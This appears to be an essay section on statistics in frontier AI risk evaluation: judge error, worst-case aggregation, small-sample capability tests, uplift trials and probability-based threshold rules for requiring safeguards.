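*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces one kind of grading error through to a risk measure. The researchers gave 631 requests for toxin-like proteins to each of 32 language models. A response counted towards a model's risk score only if an AI judge found that the model had complied, other software found the protein sequence plausible, and a classifier predicted that it was toxic. Scores ranged from 0% to 50.7%. They rest on software predictions that nobody checked by making the proteins.

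The AI judge agreed with human labels on 90% of 200 responses. To find out how much its mistakes mattered, Quan and colleagues randomly changed its labels according to the error rates in that sample and recalculated the scores. They repeated this 10,000 times and report that no score moved by more than 1.5 percentage points and that every model stayed in the same risk tier.

The analysis appears to treat the error rates as known. In the sample, the judge labeled 13 of the 106 compliant responses (12%) as refusals, but the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 7% to 20%. The rate also can't be the same for every model. At 12%, the judge would wrongly count about 77 refusals for a model that complied with all 631 requests, yet it counted none for DeepSeek-V3.

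The published intervals also don't seem to follow from the procedure. Because DeepSeek-V3 had no refusals that the simulation could relabel as compliance, relabelling could only lower its score of 24.4%. But its interval extends up to 25.6%, so the simulation probably varied something else too.

For some models, 1.5 points may be too small. In the validation sample, 13 of the 100 responses that the judge labeled as refusals were compliant. The judge labeled 42.3% of GPT-5.2's responses as refusals. If 13% of those were compliant, and they passed the other two filters as often as the rest of its compliant responses, GPT-5.2's score would rise from 24.1% to 26.4%.

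Even so, the judge's errors probably have a limited effect. If the judge labels a refusal as compliance, the response usually contains no protein sequence, so the next filter removes it. Only labeling compliance as a refusal can hide a risky response, and most of the models had few reported refusals.

Sampling error could change which tier some models fall into. The highest tier starts at 20%. Two models scored 18.4% and another scored 21.6%, so all three are 1.6 points from the boundary. If the 631 requests represent a larger population of similar requests, these scores have 95% intervals of about 3 points either way, which is enough to cross it. Similarly, the "no screening risk" tier requires a score of exactly 0%, but a model that gave no risky responses to 631 requests could still have a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

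Quan and colleagues also tried a stricter toxicity classifier. The scores fell, but the ranking of the ten models in this test hardly changed (rank correlation 0.988), so the choice of classifier matters mainly for risk models that use the scores themselves.

### Worst cases picked from noisy marks

Evaluators can also introduce bias by trying to be cautious. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard for the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI prioritises. It covers 18 models and 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks, and higher scores indicate greater safety. The pipeline runs each item under several conditions, such as a paraphrase, a change of tone, a follow-up asking the model to reconsider, and a simulated workplace scenario.

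Users can combine the results either by averaging over the conditions or by taking each item's lowest score and averaging those. The models' scores are 14 to 37 points lower under the second method than under the first.

Part of that fall could be chance. Suppose an item has five pass/fail marks, one for each condition, and the model gives a safe answer with probability q every time, regardless of the condition. The worst mark is a pass only if all five are, so

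expected worst-case score = q⁵

With q at 90%, the average score is 90 but the worst-case score is 59, even though no condition is worse than another. Here are three invented models with the same average:

| Behaviour | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe on the same 10% of items | 90 | 90 |
| Unsafe at random in 10% of responses | 90 | 59 |
| On half the items, always unsafe under one of the five conditions | 90 | 50 |

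The last model has specific weaknesses that a developer could find and fix, while the middle one is just inconsistent. Their worst-case scores are fairly close, and one mark per condition isn't enough to distinguish the two problems.

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest fall in the real results, from averages of 72.6 on the reworded items and 72.3 on the scenarios to a worst-case score of 35.8. If every response had an independent 72% chance of being safe, the worst-case score would be about 20. Its safe and unsafe answers therefore weren't spread over the items completely at random, but chance variation could still account for much of the fall.

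How much this matters depends on where the noise comes from. If the model itself is inconsistent and a malicious user can try five times, the minimum reflects a real danger, much like the chance of at least one success in k attempts in the section on rare failures. Noise from the judge can lower the minimum even when the model is safe. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but the judge wrongly marks 3% of its responses as unsafe. The model's average score is 97 and its worst-case score is 86. Adding more conditions would lower the worst-case score further, although the model would be just as safe.

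The rewording can cause the same problem. A human rater compared 96 altered items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm. For the rest, the lowest mark may come from a question that tests something else.

Emmerson and colleagues could estimate the effect of chance by running the original wording five times and taking the lowest mark on each item. If that lowered a model's score by 25 points and five different conditions lowered it by 30, only about 5 points would be due to the conditions. They could also average each condition over all the items before taking the lowest. For Claude Sonnet 5, the lower of the two published averages is 85.0, compared with a worst-case score of 73.1. This method has very little of the bias, but it would miss a model that fails different items under different conditions.

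### Ten attempts at a network attack

Some of the evaluations closest to real attacks produce very few data points. The UK AI Security Institute had two versions of one model attempt a complete attack on a simulated computer network. The earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10.

The usual standard error is unreliable with only 10 attempts. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true success rates compatible with the result. For 3 successes in 10, it runs from 7% to 65%, because a model with a true rate of 7% would get 3 or more successes only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would get 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from 26% to 88%.

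The two versions may differ in capability even though their intervals overlap a lot. With a flat prior for each, there is about a 90% chance that the later version has the higher success rate. A standard significance test (Fisher's exact test) gives a p-value of 0.37, which is far too high to establish a difference but isn't evidence that there is none. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the evaluator would need about 42 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of a significant result.

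Both intervals also cover only chance variation between attempts on one simulated network. We would learn a lot about that network from a hundred more attempts, but very little about others. An analyst who uses 60% as the success rate against real companies is treating a sample of one network as the whole population.

### A laboratory trial with few successes

Hong and colleagues (February 2026) measured uplift directly in a randomised trial in which novices attempted biology laboratory work. Of the 77 people with AI help, 4 (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) who had only the internet.

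The ratio of the two success rates suggests that AI made novices 0.79 times as likely to succeed. With so few successes, its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with a large reduction or nearly a threefold increase. It would therefore be a mistake to enter "no uplift" in a risk model just because the difference wasn't significant.

A Bayesian analysis of the individual tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more precise than the one for the whole series because far more people completed single tasks. But Hong and colleagues ran the analysis after seeing the results, which gave them more freedom to choose it. Uplift on one task also isn't the same as uplift on a complete project.

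If we treat the logarithm of the uplift as normally distributed, that interval implies roughly an 85% chance that AI helped at all, a 42% chance that it raised success by at least half, and a 13% chance that it at least doubled success. If a policy required safeguards at an uplift of 1.5, a plug-in analysis would not trigger them because the point estimate is 1.4, even though there is a 42% chance that the true uplift meets the threshold.

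The uncertainty grows if an attacker has to complete several tasks. For two tasks with the same unknown uplift, and baseline success rates low enough that the ratio doesn't hit a ceiling, the interval for the combined uplift is 0.55 to 6.9. The average combined uplift is about 2.4, while squaring the point estimate gives 2.0. The trial used AI models from mid-2025, so someone assessing a current model also has to estimate how much its greater capability changes these numbers.

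### Acting on the probability of being over the line

A plug-in threshold rule requires safeguards when the estimate exceeds the threshold, while a probability rule requires them when the probability that the true value exceeds the threshold is high enough. How high it must be depends on how bad it would be to omit necessary safeguards compared with requiring unnecessary ones.

Let q be the probability that the model is over the line. Let A be the cost of imposing safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and B the cost of failing to impose necessary ones. Imposing safeguards has an expected cost of mistakes of (1 − q) × A, and not imposing them has one of q × B. Safeguards are therefore the better choice when

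q > A / (A + B)

If a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 20%. If it is 19 times as bad, the cut-off is 5%. If the two are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, and for a roughly symmetrical distribution the rule then gives the same answer as comparing the point estimate with the line.

For the invented developer in the first section, the probability of being over the threshold was 17%, or about 21% after adding uncertainty from the choice of judge. Leaving out that uncertainty would change the decision if the cut-off were 20%, but not if it were 5% or 50%.

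Now suppose a policy requires safeguards if a model's true success rate on the simulated network is at least 50%. With a flat prior, ten attempts give these probabilities:

| Successes in 10 attempts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the true rate is 50% or more | 0.6% | 3.3% | 11% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

The plug-in rule requires safeguards from 5 successes. With a 5% cut-off, the probability rule requires them from 3, so it would have applied to both versions of the UK AI Security Institute's model. The next table shows how often each rule makes a mistake, first for a model that is safely under the line and then for one that is slightly over it:

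| Safeguards required from | True rate 30%: unnecessary safeguards | True rate 55%: missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 successes in 10 | 15% | 26% |
| 3 successes in 10 | 62% | 3% |
| 42 successes in 100 | under 1% | under 1% |

With only ten attempts, the probability rule imposes unnecessary safeguards on most models with a true rate of 30%. With 100 attempts, the same 5% cut-off corresponds to 42 successes, and both mistakes become rare. A developer that believes its model is below the threshold therefore has a good reason to run more tests. The plug-in rule provides less incentive because it treats 40% from ten attempts the same as 40% from 100.

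This reasoning applies to a policy that sets a fixed capability threshold. If the policy instead limits expected annual damage, the relevant number is the mean of the risk model's full distribution, including the effects of shared errors and curvature. A developer can compare this one number with the limit, but has to propagate the uncertainty first to calculate it correctly.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a system that would apply a probability rule continuously after deployment. It treats the risks from an AI system's training data, hardware and model as latent states, meaning quantities that nobody observes directly, and updates its estimates as the system interacts with the world. The goal is

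Pr(every component's risk stays within its budget for the next T periods) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the acceptable chance of going over. Requiring this for all T periods together is demanding. A system with an independent 2% chance of exceeding its budget each month has about a 22% chance of doing so at least once in a year.

Banerjee and Raju prove that their system can meet this goal under certain conditions, including well-calibrated probabilities and interventions that keep the risk down. Calibration will be difficult when serious harm is rare. They also concede that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is responsible, a problem similar to telling whether high scores come from good answers or a lenient judge. Before choosing an intervention, the system reduces each component's distribution to a rating. The rating can account for the distribution's spread, but if it doesn't, two components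 with the same average and very different chances of a serious breach will get the same treatment.

### The case for simple rules

Anyone can check whether a single score exceeds a fixed threshold, and a developer can't easily explain away a result that does. A rule based on the probability that the true success rate exceeds the threshold gives the developer more to dispute, because that probability depends on the choice of prior. With a flat prior, 3 successes in 10 attempts leave an 11% chance that the true rate is at least 50%. A developer who claimed that results from earlier models justified a prior centred on 10%, worth ten attempts of evidence, would get 0.2% from the same data. Few regulators could quickly tell whether that prior was reasonable.

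A developer can manipulate the plug-in rule by choosing how many attempts to run and when to stop. A model with a true success rate of 55% has a 26% chance of scoring below a 50% threshold in ten attempts. If the developer ran three sets of ten attempts and reported only the lowest score, that chance would rise to about 60%.

The policy can solve both problems by fixing the prior, the cut-off and the number of attempts before testing starts. Risk management normally works this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes setting the criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before anyone analyses the risk. With these choices fixed, the probability rule becomes an instruction such as "apply the safeguards if the model succeeds in 3 or more of 10 attempts", which is as simple to audit as the plug-in rule. *Noisy but Valid*, covered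 earlier, similarly converts uncertainty about a judge into a stricter limit on the failure rate the judge reports.

A fixed count works only while the test stays the same. If the evaluator changes the judge or adds tasks, someone has to recalculate the count, which requires more information than the old pass rate.

Simple scores are also easier to read than to interpret. In a survey of 21 people who tried Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard, 20 agreed that they understood what the score meant, but only 10 that they understood what it did not represent. The participants were a convenience sample rating their own understanding, so the exact numbers don't mean much. Still, a score on its own probably gives many readers more confidence than the evidence justifies.

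A reasonable policy would base the decision on a simple count and publish the evidence behind it: the successes and attempts on each task, the judge's calibration results, and how bad each kind of mistake is assumed to be. A regulator who thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 19 times, could then work out that the safeguards should start at 2 successes in 10.
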